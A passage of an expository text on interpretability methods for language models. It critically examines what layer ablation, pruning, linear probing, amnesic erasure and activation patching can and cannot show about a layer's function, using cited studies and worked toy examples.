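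To locate reasoning more precisely, Song and colleagues removed single attention heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. Some removals lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points, and they call those heads "reasoning heads". But layer 35 is the model's last layer, so these heads might only help turn a result that earlier layers computed into the right token.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, looked more closely at damaged models that can choose an answer but not produce it. They removed half of the weights of Qwen3-8B, scattered throughout the model, and asked it the same questions in both formats. When the model wrote its answers, it lost 21 percent of the accuracy it could lose, compared with only 5 percent under likelihood scoring.

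For example, the intact model answered that the Azores were discovered "Around 1427". After the damage it answered "the 15th century", which Wen and colleagues count as wrong, although it is only less precise. It still chose the right date from a list. In cases like this, the first token of the right answer typically fell from first to third or fourth in the model's predictions. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer barely changed, from 57.0 percent before the damage to 56.3 percent after.

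Generation is the better test of whether a damaged model is still usable. But a large drop in generation scores doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge or the ability to work out the answer, because the right answer may have been only slightly less probable than the one the model gave.

### What deep-layer pruning missed

This difference helps interpret an older pruning result. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed blocks of neighbouring layers from several models, choosing blocks that hardly changed the direction of the residual stream, and then briefly retrained the models to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B, an 80-layer model from 2023, could lose up to about half its layers before its MMLU accuracy collapsed. The limit was about 35 percent for Mistral-7B and 20 percent for the Qwen models they tested.

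MMLU and the other main benchmark, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, only test whether a model can choose the right answer, so results on them are not enough to conclude that the deeper layers are mostly redundant. Gromov and colleagues also found that loss on ordinary text rose steadily as they removed layers, and that accuracy on GSM8K began to fall with the first layers they removed. They suggested that shallow layers are important for knowledge and deeper ones for more complicated computation, such as mathematical reasoning.

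They also considered whether the deeper layers might be needed just to write long answers. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat until they had removed many layers, which counts against this explanation. But the intact model scored only about 43 percent this way, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly, so the written reasoning may not have contributed much to the answers.

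The format of the test can't fully explain why removal harms some tasks more than others either. HellaSwag is multiple choice, but accuracy on it also fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. Song and colleagues found that HellaSwag accuracy hardly depended on later layers, but they used a different model and removed only one layer at a time, so the remaining layers may have compensated.

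More retraining does not easily close the gap between multiple-choice tests and tests that require written answers. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and retrained the model. It kept nearly 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63.4 percent on tests that required written answers. Full retraining on GSM8K problems raised a pruned Llama's score on that test from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, still below the intact model's 79.3 percent.

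### Vision and reasoning at different depths

Comparing tasks becomes harder still when researchers use a different intervention for each. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, which studied models that process both images and text. To find the layers involved in vision, they used pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the text they contained. They replaced one image's activations at a chosen layer with the other's and counted how often the model's answer changed. To find the layers involved in reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time and measured errors on GSM8K and MATH500, which contain no images.

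Swapping images had the most effect in the early and middle layers, and skipping layers harmed mathematics most in the last third of the model. Li and colleagues therefore associate vision with the early and middle layers and reasoning with the late ones.

These results don't amount to a double dissociation. By the late layers, attention may already have copied the relevant visual information from the image positions to the text positions. Swapping activations at the image positions would then have no effect, even if late layers were still processing that information. The mathematics tests can't rule this out, because they involve no visual information. It would be more informative to skip each layer and test the model on both image questions and text-only mathematics.

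Li and colleagues say they could not use swaps for reasoning because no particular tokens correspond to it. They describe their regions as a "functional reference frame", not as precise boundaries. This may be good enough to compare where different kinds of training change a model, as they set out to do, but it would not justify calling a particular late layer a reasoning layer.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports an actual double dissociation, using the same two tests after each kind of damage:

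| Parts disabled | Change in factual recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts selected for recall | −15% | −2% |
| Parts selected for reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, equal in number | −2% | −2% |

The greater difficulty of arithmetic, or of reasoning in general, can't explain both of the first two results. But the parts were a mix of layers, attention heads and neurons (single hidden units), and the layers classified as specialised for recall were spread between layers 3 and 25.

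*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found even greater selectivity among neurons. Across six models and 46 tasks, disabling neurons selected for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. A layer that contains selective neurons need not be selective itself, because its neurons can matter for different tasks.

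### Ruling out general damage

A claim that removing certain parts of a model harms some tasks more than others needs a comparison with the effect of removing other parts. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen parts. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing random layers lowered average accuracy about as much as removing the same number of layers of one type. Without this control, readers might have attributed the whole drop to the type of layer.

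But removing the same number of layers does not always cause the same amount of damage. The effect of removing six random layers varied widely because some of the random selections included critical early layers. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a similar problem with attention heads. Random heads were a good control in later layers, where removing them did almost nothing, but the results were erratic in layer 0. This is another reason to be cautious about labels such as "input parser".

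In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six language models to predict brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing a small set of weights that mattered for all three languages reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60 percent. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language.

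The models may have needed the shared weights to work at all. Removing them raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million, far worse than if it had guessed uniformly from its vocabulary. Cui and colleagues compared the results with those of random damage, but acknowledge that this doesn't fully rule out a general breakdown. They recommend varying the amount of damage and comparing different removals that harm language modelling equally. They also caution that "core" means only that the weights were important for all three languages by their measure, and does not imply a single language-independent algorithm.

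To apply both recommendations to a layer, we could first gradually reduce its contribution to the residual stream. If the model fails at mathematics while its trivia performance and its loss on ordinary text are still nearly normal, a general breakdown is a less likely explanation. We could then damage other layers until the loss on ordinary text rises by the same amount, and check whether mathematics performance drops as much.

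Raw drops in accuracy are not comparable if guessing works better on one test than on another. A fall from 80 to 65 percent removes half of the model's advantage over guessing on yes-or-no questions, but less than a fifth on open questions where guessing almost never works. If $d$ is the share of this advantage that the model loses, as in the measure that Hinostroza and colleagues proposed, we can write the selectivity of layer *l* for mathematics as

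$$S_l = \big(d_{\text{maths}}(l) - d_{\text{trivia}}(l)\big) - \big(d_{\text{maths}}(c) - d_{\text{trivia}}(c)\big)$$

where *c* is damage elsewhere that raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. Suppose removing a layer costs the model 70 percent of its advantage in mathematics and 20 percent in trivia. If the comparison damage costs 65 and 20 percent, the layer's selectivity is only 5 points, because mathematics is fragile in general. If it costs 30 and 25 percent, the selectivity is 45 points.

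The tasks should also differ in as few ways as possible. GSM8K and TriviaQA differ in the knowledge they require, the length of the answers and the need for arithmetic. A better pair would be two versions of the same word problem, one of which supplies the result of every calculation, so the model only has to decide which results to use. If removing a layer harmed only the version without the results, the layer would matter for calculating and not for planning. The model should write its answer in both versions, so it can't succeed by guessing from a list.

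### From selective damage to an operation

We would learn much more from a selective effect that survived these controls than from a rise in perplexity. In SmolLM2-135M, for instance, it would be evidence against the possibility that layer 11 supplies a constant that almost every task needs, but we still wouldn't know what the layer computes.

For example, suppose we extend the toy model that adds numbers with a separate part that names capital cities. Removing layer 1 would make every sum come out as 0 and leave the capitals unaffected, while removing the new part would affect only the capitals. This is a perfect double dissociation without any general damage, but layer 1 still only writes the number 10. The model needs it for addition, but it doesn't perform the addition, just as the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed didn't perform that game.

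Layer 23 of Qwen might contribute to arithmetic by combining two numbers, or by bringing the right numbers from earlier in the text to the position where a later layer combines them. Removing the layer should also make the model worse at copying a number from the question if the layer brings the numbers, but not if it only combines them.

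## What probing shows about a layer

Knowing what information is available before and after a layer helps researchers tell whether the layer combines two numbers or only moves them to the right place. They usually look for that information with linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations.

Suppose we want to know where a model represents parts of speech. We run it on sentences whose words linguists have already tagged as nouns, verbs and so on, and save each word's residual-stream vector at every layer. We keep the model frozen, which means that its own weights don't change. For each layer we then train a separate probe that computes

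$$p = \text{softmax}(W x_l + b)$$

*W* has one row of weights per tag, *b* is a list of constants, and *p* gives a probability for each tag. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. We then test the probes on new sentences and plot their accuracy against depth.

### What a rise with depth means

Probe accuracy often rises with depth. A rise at one position has two likely causes. Attention may have brought in information from other positions, or a layer may have put information that was already there into a form that a weighted sum can use. The vectors at all positions together can't contain more information about the text than the starting vectors did, because the layers compute everything from those starting vectors.

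For example, suppose two entries of a vector, *a* and *b*, are each 0 or 1, and we probe for whether they differ. The vector contains the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. If a layer writes the product *ab* into a third entry, a linear probe can compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 if the entries differ and 0 if they don't. Accuracy rises from 75 to 100 percent because the layer added a useful product, but the probe is what combined that product with *a* and *b* to determine whether they differ.

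A probe's accuracy is sometimes about the same at every layer. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, accuracy stayed near 90 to 100 percent at all depths, so this result doesn't identify a particular layer where the models deal with inflection. A probe for the word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", was accurate in early layers and less accurate in later ones.

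Results also depend on which vector inside a layer we probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 evaluations of large language models. The best combination of layer and vector never included the residual stream at the end of a layer, which is the vector researchers usually probe.

### The "classical pipeline" in BERT

The idea that early layers handle grammar and later ones handle meaning comes largely from a probing study of BERT, a 2018 model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and later identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether information for these steps appears in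 the same order across the 24 layers of BERT-large.

They used eight labelling tasks and two measures. For the first measure, a probe received a weighted mix of all layers and learned the weights in training, so a high weight suggests that a layer is useful for the task. For the second, they trained a series of probes, starting with one that could use only the starting vectors and giving each later probe one more layer. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement from adding layer *l*, the "expected layer" for a task is

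$$\frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing).

This order is based on averages, which can be misleading. A task whose score improved by 5 points at layer 1 and by another 5 at layer 23 would have an expected layer of 12, even though its score did not improve there. In BERT, information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, but for some of the tasks about meaning it was spread across nearly all of them. The two measures also gave different results for many tasks, with scores improving most in layers 1 to 7 and the highest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20.

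Individual sentences did not always follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They labelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing being smoked, a step that supposedly comes later.

According to *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), Niu and colleagues (2022) challenged the pipeline picture by showing that reported differences between layers may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. The same paper cites He and colleagues (2024), who found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, in a pattern that varied with sentence complexity. Labelling BERT's layers by the pipeline would at least require showing that the order holds for other positions and training runs.

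Tenney and colleagues caution that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. Even if the order in which such patterns appear across layers were undisputed, it would not show that the early layers parse sentences.

### Information that a layer didn't compute or doesn't use

Because the residual stream is a running sum, so is a linear probe's score. If *w* is one row of the probe's weights, the score after layer 11 is

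$$w \cdot x_{12} = w \cdot x_0 + w \cdot f_0(x_0) + \dots + w \cdot f_{11}(x_{11})$$

If layer 3 had already written the information, the terms for layers 4 to 11 could all be zero.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on a layer's update, $x_{l+1} - x_l$, instead of the whole stream, which removes much of the information that was already in the stream. But a layer can copy information from the stream into its update, so a successful probe shows that the layer wrote the information, but not that the layer computed it.

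The model may also never use the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes tests on models that answer questions about images. Probes could extract details of the image that the question asked about, but also details that it didn't.

Information can even be readable before a model has learned anything. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer trained on an arithmetic task with inputs *N*, *B* and *D*. One possible algorithm for the task needs the intermediate values $B^D$ and $N/B^D$, and linear probes accounted for 96 to 100 percent of the variance in these values. This isn't strong evidence that the model uses the algorithm, because such values were also substantially readable before training, when the network couldn't have been running any algorithm for the task.

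Changing a layer's activations does not show that the model uses the information a probe finds there if we judge the result with the same kind of probe. Li and Subramani added a vector to the activations for "jumped" to move them from past tense towards the "-ing" form. This often worked, but they measured success by whether their linear classifier's output changed, not by what the model predicted next.

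### Control tasks

High accuracy may also come from the probe itself. If the layer's activations identify the word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a class.

To test how much a probe can memorise, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

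They tested it on ELMo, which is older than BERT and uses recurrent networks instead of attention. The control accuracies in the last two rows can be calculated from the other columns.

| Source of the vectors | Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
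| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one at predicting real tags, but it could memorise nearly all the random ones, so its high accuracy reveals little about ELMo. The untrained network is another reason for caution, since probing accuracy on it was only 0.3 points lower than on ELMo's second layer.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on layer 1 were slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, but those on layer 2 were clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify at layer 1, which is closer to the input, so probes there may depend more on memorisation. The same could be true of layer 1 of SmolLM2-135M, where a probe for grammar might do well mainly by identifying the word.

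*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The control is therefore an unnatural task, and a probe that only memorises each word's tag does best on it.

Low selectivity is also hard to interpret when the property is word identity itself. Li and Subramani found selectivity near zero for a word's base form and concluded that surface correlations explained most of the high accuracy in early layers. But a probe has to recognise "walked" to give either its base form or its random label, so selectivity could be close to zero even if the layer represented every word perfectly.

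Control tasks were still a standard check in 2026, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They help separate what the layer represents from what the probe has learned, but they don't test whether the model uses the information.

### Erasing what a probe can read

Amnesic probing directly tests whether a model uses a property encoded in its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. If BERT uses parts of speech for this task, erasing information about them should make its predictions worse.

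For the erasure, they used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction *w* of length 1, this means replacing each vector *x* with $x - (x \cdot w)\,w$. The probe now gets a score of zero for every input.
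3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, because other directions may carry the same information.
4. Remove the new probe's directions too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Combine all the removals into one projection, apply it to the activations and let the model continue from there.

Linear erasure can leave information that a nonlinear classifier can still recover. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of linear erasure to remove gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network could still predict it with 85 percent accuracy.

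Removing many directions harms the model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. In their tests on BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 entries, the intact model identified about 94 percent of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
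|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Parts of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases well, but erasing that information did no harm to the model's performance. Parts of speech could be identified about as accurately as names, but erasing information about parts of speech did three times as much damage as erasing information about names. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with damage, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

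The dependency row is the most relevant to parsing but the least informative. The erasure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words hidden, accuracy was 4.67 percent after both kinds of removal. They nevertheless conclude that BERT needs dependency information to predict words.

They also erased properties at earlier layers, and the results again differed from those of probing. When the words were hidden, erasing parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers. When the words were visible, probes could read parts of speech with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer. Erasing them did the most harm at layer 11, where it caused a drop of 41 percentage points, whereas the pipeline picture puts parts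 of speech early.

### When the erased information is still there

As a quicker test, many researchers delete only the direction that a probe found and take a small drop in accuracy as evidence that the model doesn't need the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test is unreliable because the information usually survives the deletion.

Jiang trained small four-layer models on three formal tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones so far (Parity), the result of successive rearrangements of three objects, and the nesting depth of each position in a sequence of brackets. The models included transformers and Mamba models, which keep a running state instead of using attention. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For the bracket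 task in a transformer, probe accuracy was 100 percent before and after the deletion.

For example, suppose a model stores a value *y*, which is 0 or 1, twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry. The model fails if it also reads the first entry, even though *y* is still there, and keeps working if it reads the second, even though it needs *y*. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs *y*.

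In this example, choosing a better direction would solve the problem. The average vector is (0, 0) when *y* is 0 and (1, 1) when *y* is 1. Removing the direction between these averages turns every vector into (0, 0), which erases *y* completely. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) recommends this kind of projection. In word vectors, a single projection removed linear gender information about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed other information less. It might also do less damage to language models than removing hundreds of directions does.

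Jiang used the iterative method instead, and the results changed dramatically. For Parity and the rearrangement task, deleting one direction had cost the models at most 4.9 percent of their above-chance accuracy. Iterative erasure cost 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 3.9 percent for equally many random directions. (An appendix gives single-direction losses of 19 and 32 percent for two of the Parity models, so the contrast may be smaller than this.)

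Two larger pretrained models, which Jiang had trained further on Parity, gave a similar result. Erasure removed 0.71 of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 0.89 of Mamba-130M's, while random removal reduced each by less than 0.03. A model with 98 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task would fall to about 64 percent if it lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy.

These figures are uncertain. The loss in Pythia had a standard deviation of 0.35 across four training runs. The erasure was also incomplete. Probes fell to chance in only four of 16 runs before reaching Jiang's limit of 256 removed directions, so Jiang regards the losses as lower bounds. On the bracket task, removing 256 random directions caused a loss of 0.42 in Pythia, so the loss of 0.92 from targeted erasure is harder to interpret.

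Jiang also compared the layer where a probe did best with the layer where deleting the probe's direction did most damage. On the bracket task, they were different layers in every pretrained model:

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss from deletion there | Most damaging layer | Loss from deletion there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
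| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In Mamba, a label based on readability would go to layer 23, where deletion had almost no effect. The evidence is weaker for the Pythia models because their largest losses had standard deviations of 19 and 23 points. On the other two tasks, readability and deletion loss both peaked at the last layer of Pythia-160M, though the losses were tiny. This comparison also used single-direction deletion, so it shows where a model is fragile but not where it needs the information.

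Some evidence also supports probes. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on the same bracket sequences but for different tasks. After layer 2, a probe for the type of the innermost open bracket was 96 percent accurate in models trained to predict that type, but only 54 percent accurate in models trained to predict nesting depth, where guessing would give 50 percent. Probe results therefore sometimes reflect what a model has learned to do, although the difference did not appear in models with 1.4 billion parameters.

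All these tasks are much simpler than ordinary language, and the largest model Jiang tested layer by layer has 410 million parameters. Linear erasure can also miss information that the model still uses. In one run on Parity, a Mamba model solved the task as well after erasure as before, although a new linear probe did no better than guessing.

### What a probe would have to show for an "input parser"

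For layer 1 of SmolLM2-135M, we could start with a property that requires some parsing, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the model has to predict "are" after reading "cabinet". We would probe the vector at "cabinet", using all four combinations of "key" or "keys" with "cabinet" or "cabinets" equally often, so that the current word gives no clue to the answer.

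If layer 1 computes the feature, a probe for it should do little better than guessing on the vector that enters the layer and much better on the vector that leaves it. The probe should also succeed on what the layer itself adds to the vector. Otherwise, layer 0 may have computed the feature.

The probe should then work for nouns that were not in its training data, and work much better than the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. New sentence structures would be a harder test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), predictions from probes for nesting depth and distance still correlated with the right values on unfamiliar sequences, but were less accurate than always guessing the average.

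Finally, erasing the property from layer 1's contribution should make the model choose the wrong verb more often than removing the same number of random directions does. A newly trained probe should confirm that the erasure worked. Erasing the property from the whole stream would be less informative because that would also remove what layer 0 wrote.

If layer 1 passed all these tests, we would know that it supplies information about the subject that the model uses, but not how it finds the subject. An attention head that always copied the grammatical number of the first noun would pass, but it would fail on "Near the cabinets, the key is on the table", so we should test sentences like this before calling the layer a parser.

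The tests also wouldn't explain why damaging layer 1 added 3.35 nats to the loss. Most of that increase could come from something else the layer does, such as joining word-pieces. Erasure only shows that the model gets worse without the information. If the layer supplies the subject's number, changing that number from plural to singular should make the model switch from "are" to "is". We can test this with activation patching.

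## What activation patching shows about a layer

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. To test whether a layer supplies the grammatical number of the subject, we could use "The keys to the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and "The key to the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, although nothing is wrong with either. Here the clean prompt is the one with "keys". The score can be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which is positive when the model gives "are" the higher probability.

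The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, note the score and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the score.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation at one chosen layer and token position with the one saved from the clean run. Let the later layers continue from there, and note the score.

The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match. The usual summary of the result is the recovery:

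$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −2 and the patched score is 2.5. The recovery is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.75. Patching a single activation restored three quarters of the difference, and the model now ranks "are" higher although its prompt contains "key". Recovery can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patched score of −3 would give −0.17, and one of 5 would give 1.17.

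The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English, begin with "The" and end with "cabinet". Anything a layer does identically for both has no effect on the recovery, however much the model depends on it.

### Copying in both directions

Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore "are" when everything else comes from the prompt with "key". Noising, which copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the model to keep preferring "are".

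Denoising and noising can give opposite results. Suppose attention heads A and B both carry the subject's number and either is enough. Denoising A restores the whole score, but noising A doesn't change it, because B still carries the right number. If the model needs both heads, denoising A doesn't change the score, and noising A removes the whole score difference.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

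$$I = s(c,c) - s(k,c) - s(c,k) + s(k,k)$$

Here $s(r,m)$ is the score when the component's activation comes from prompt *m* and the rest of the model runs on prompt *r*. The clean prompt is *c* and the corrupted prompt is *k*. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, *I* is −1 when either head alone is enough and +1 when success requires both heads.

One experiment measured the effects of denoising (restoring a head's original activation in a run on the corrupted prompt) and noising (the reverse) for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. It used 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts, in which the corrupted prompts repeat no name. A layer 9 head that copies the right name to the output ranked first under denoising, with an effect of 2.575, but twelfth under noising, with an effect of only 0.294. Nine heads that help to find the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They all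 ranked in the top 26 under noising, but between 19th and 139th under denoising. Restoring one of these heads has little effect when the heads it works with are still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the two directions was only 0.15 on this task. It was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in one singular or plural word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when changing the prompt changes the activations only slightly, so the cabinet example should be a favourable case. Their argument applies to heads and to any other component that information can bypass, including every layer of a transformer.

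### Contrasts and levels

In the toy model that adds two numbers, layer 1 always writes 10, and skipping it turns every answer into 0. Patching the layer changes nothing. If we run the model on 20 + 5 and copy in what layer 1 wrote for 3 + 4, we replace 10 with 10, and the answer is still 25. Patching therefore shows that the layer does not carry the numbers, although ablation shows that the model needs it.

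*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives the general rule for a simplified model in which components add their contributions to a score. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs (a contrast), while ablating it changes the score by its whole contribution on one input (a level). Layer 1 of the toy example has a contrast of 0 and a level of 10.

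A component can also look important under patching and dispensable under ablation. In an example of the kind Khemais constructs, a model answers "yes" if the sum of two components' contributions is positive and "no" if it is negative. Both components contribute 1 on one input and −0.5 on another, so the second input's score is −1. Copying one component's contribution from the first input into the second gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer to "yes". Removing that contribution from the second input instead leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Both results hold for either component. Patching measures the effect of replacing −0.5 with 1, while ablation measures the effect of replacing it with 0, so the results differ even though nothing in the model compensates for the loss.

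Khemais found a similar case in a small trained transformer. The model saw a list of keys and values, then a marker and a token, and had to give the value for the right key. Under one marker, the token was the key itself, and under the other, it was a stand-in that the model had to translate back into the key. Patching the output of the first layer's feed-forward part between the two formats gave a median recovery of 1.043, so patching this site alone was enough to reproduce the whole difference between them. Yet after Khemais removed the relevant directions from the weights that produce this output, the model still answered 57 percent of the stand-in questions correctly. Nearly all its wrong answers came from looking up the stand-in as if it were the key, so the ablation had damaged the translation but left the lookup intact. Some of the correct answers may be due to incomplete removal,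 since the ablation took out only a few directions.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing the output of each attention and feed-forward part of GPT-2 small with swapping in that part's output from another prompt, at the last token of prompts about facts. The model's top prediction after "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" was "Yahoo", which fell to 95th place when they swapped in the output of layer 0's feed-forward part from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Over 500 pairs of prompts, this part ranked first of 24 by the effect of swapping but ninth by the effect of zeroing. Swapping did 2.3 times as much harm as zeroing, measured by the squared change in the score.

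To find out what the part contributed, they varied what the two prompts had in common:

| What the two prompts share | Swap effect, layer 0 feed-forward part | Swap effect, layer 9 attention part |
|---|---|---|
| Neither subject nor relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Relation | 0.081 | little changed |

Layer 0's contribution depended mostly on the relation, such as "is owned by", while layer 9's depended mostly on the subject. Ablation scores could not have shown this difference. But layer 0 may be responding to the last word of the prompt rather than to the relation itself, because prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, and at the last position an early layer processes mainly that word.

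The result for layer 0 was reversed in the Mary-and-John task, where zeroing its feed-forward part did more damage than swapping. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 0's attention part ranked first for facts. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a role depends on the task and the swap and is "not a fixed anatomical label".

### The whole stream or one layer's contribution

Patching can easily attribute the effects of earlier layers to a later one. The residual-stream vector that leaves layer 11 contains everything that layers 0 to 10 wrote, so copying it between runs tests layers 0 to 11 together. If we copied the whole stream at every position, the recovery would be exactly 1 at any depth, because later layers compute everything from it.

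Copying the stream at a single position has the same weakness. In the cabinet example, copying the vector at "keys" after layer 1 would probably give a recovery close to 1 even if layers 0 and 1 did nothing there, because the starting vector already identifies the word and attention in later layers could still use it. That recovery would therefore not be evidence that layer 1 parses anything.

To test one layer, we have to exchange only its own contribution. If $x'_l$ is the vector that enters layer *l* in the other run, the patched vector is

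$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x'_l)$$

The table gives the toy model's answer to 20 + 5 after copying activations from its run on 3 + 4, so an answer of 7 means full recovery.

| Layer | Answer, whole running value copied | Recovery | Answer, only the layer's contribution copied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (writes 10) | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 (multiplies by the sum) | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 (divides by 10) | 7 | 1 | 187 | −9 |

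Copying the whole value makes layer 3 look as important for addition as layer 2, although layer 3 only divides by ten. Copying only layer 3's contribution avoids this mistake but gives a strange answer. For 3 + 4, layer 3 lowers the running value from 70 to 7, a contribution of −63. For 20 + 5, the value entering layer 3 is 250, so adding the copied contribution gives 187. The model never combines 250 with −63 when it runs normally. A recovery far outside the normal range is therefore a sign that the patch has created an unnatural state, and it does not measure how much addition the layer performs.

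Whole-stream patches can still be useful when run at successive layers. If patching the last position recovers almost nothing before layer 11 and almost everything after it, layer 11 has probably brought the information there, and patching only that layer's contribution can confirm this.

Researchers can narrow the patch further, to what one layer passes to one other layer. To patch the path from layer *i* to layer *j*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, subtract layer *i*'s output in the current run from layer *j*'s input and add layer *i*'s output from the corrupted run. All other layers still receive the original output of layer *i*.

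One study tested a 48-layer Mamba model on sentences that introduce three names and repeat two of them, leaving the model to supply the third. Zeroing a layer's contribution and swapping its input both pointed to layers 0 and 39. But these tests did not show whether the layers moved information between tokens or processed each token separately.

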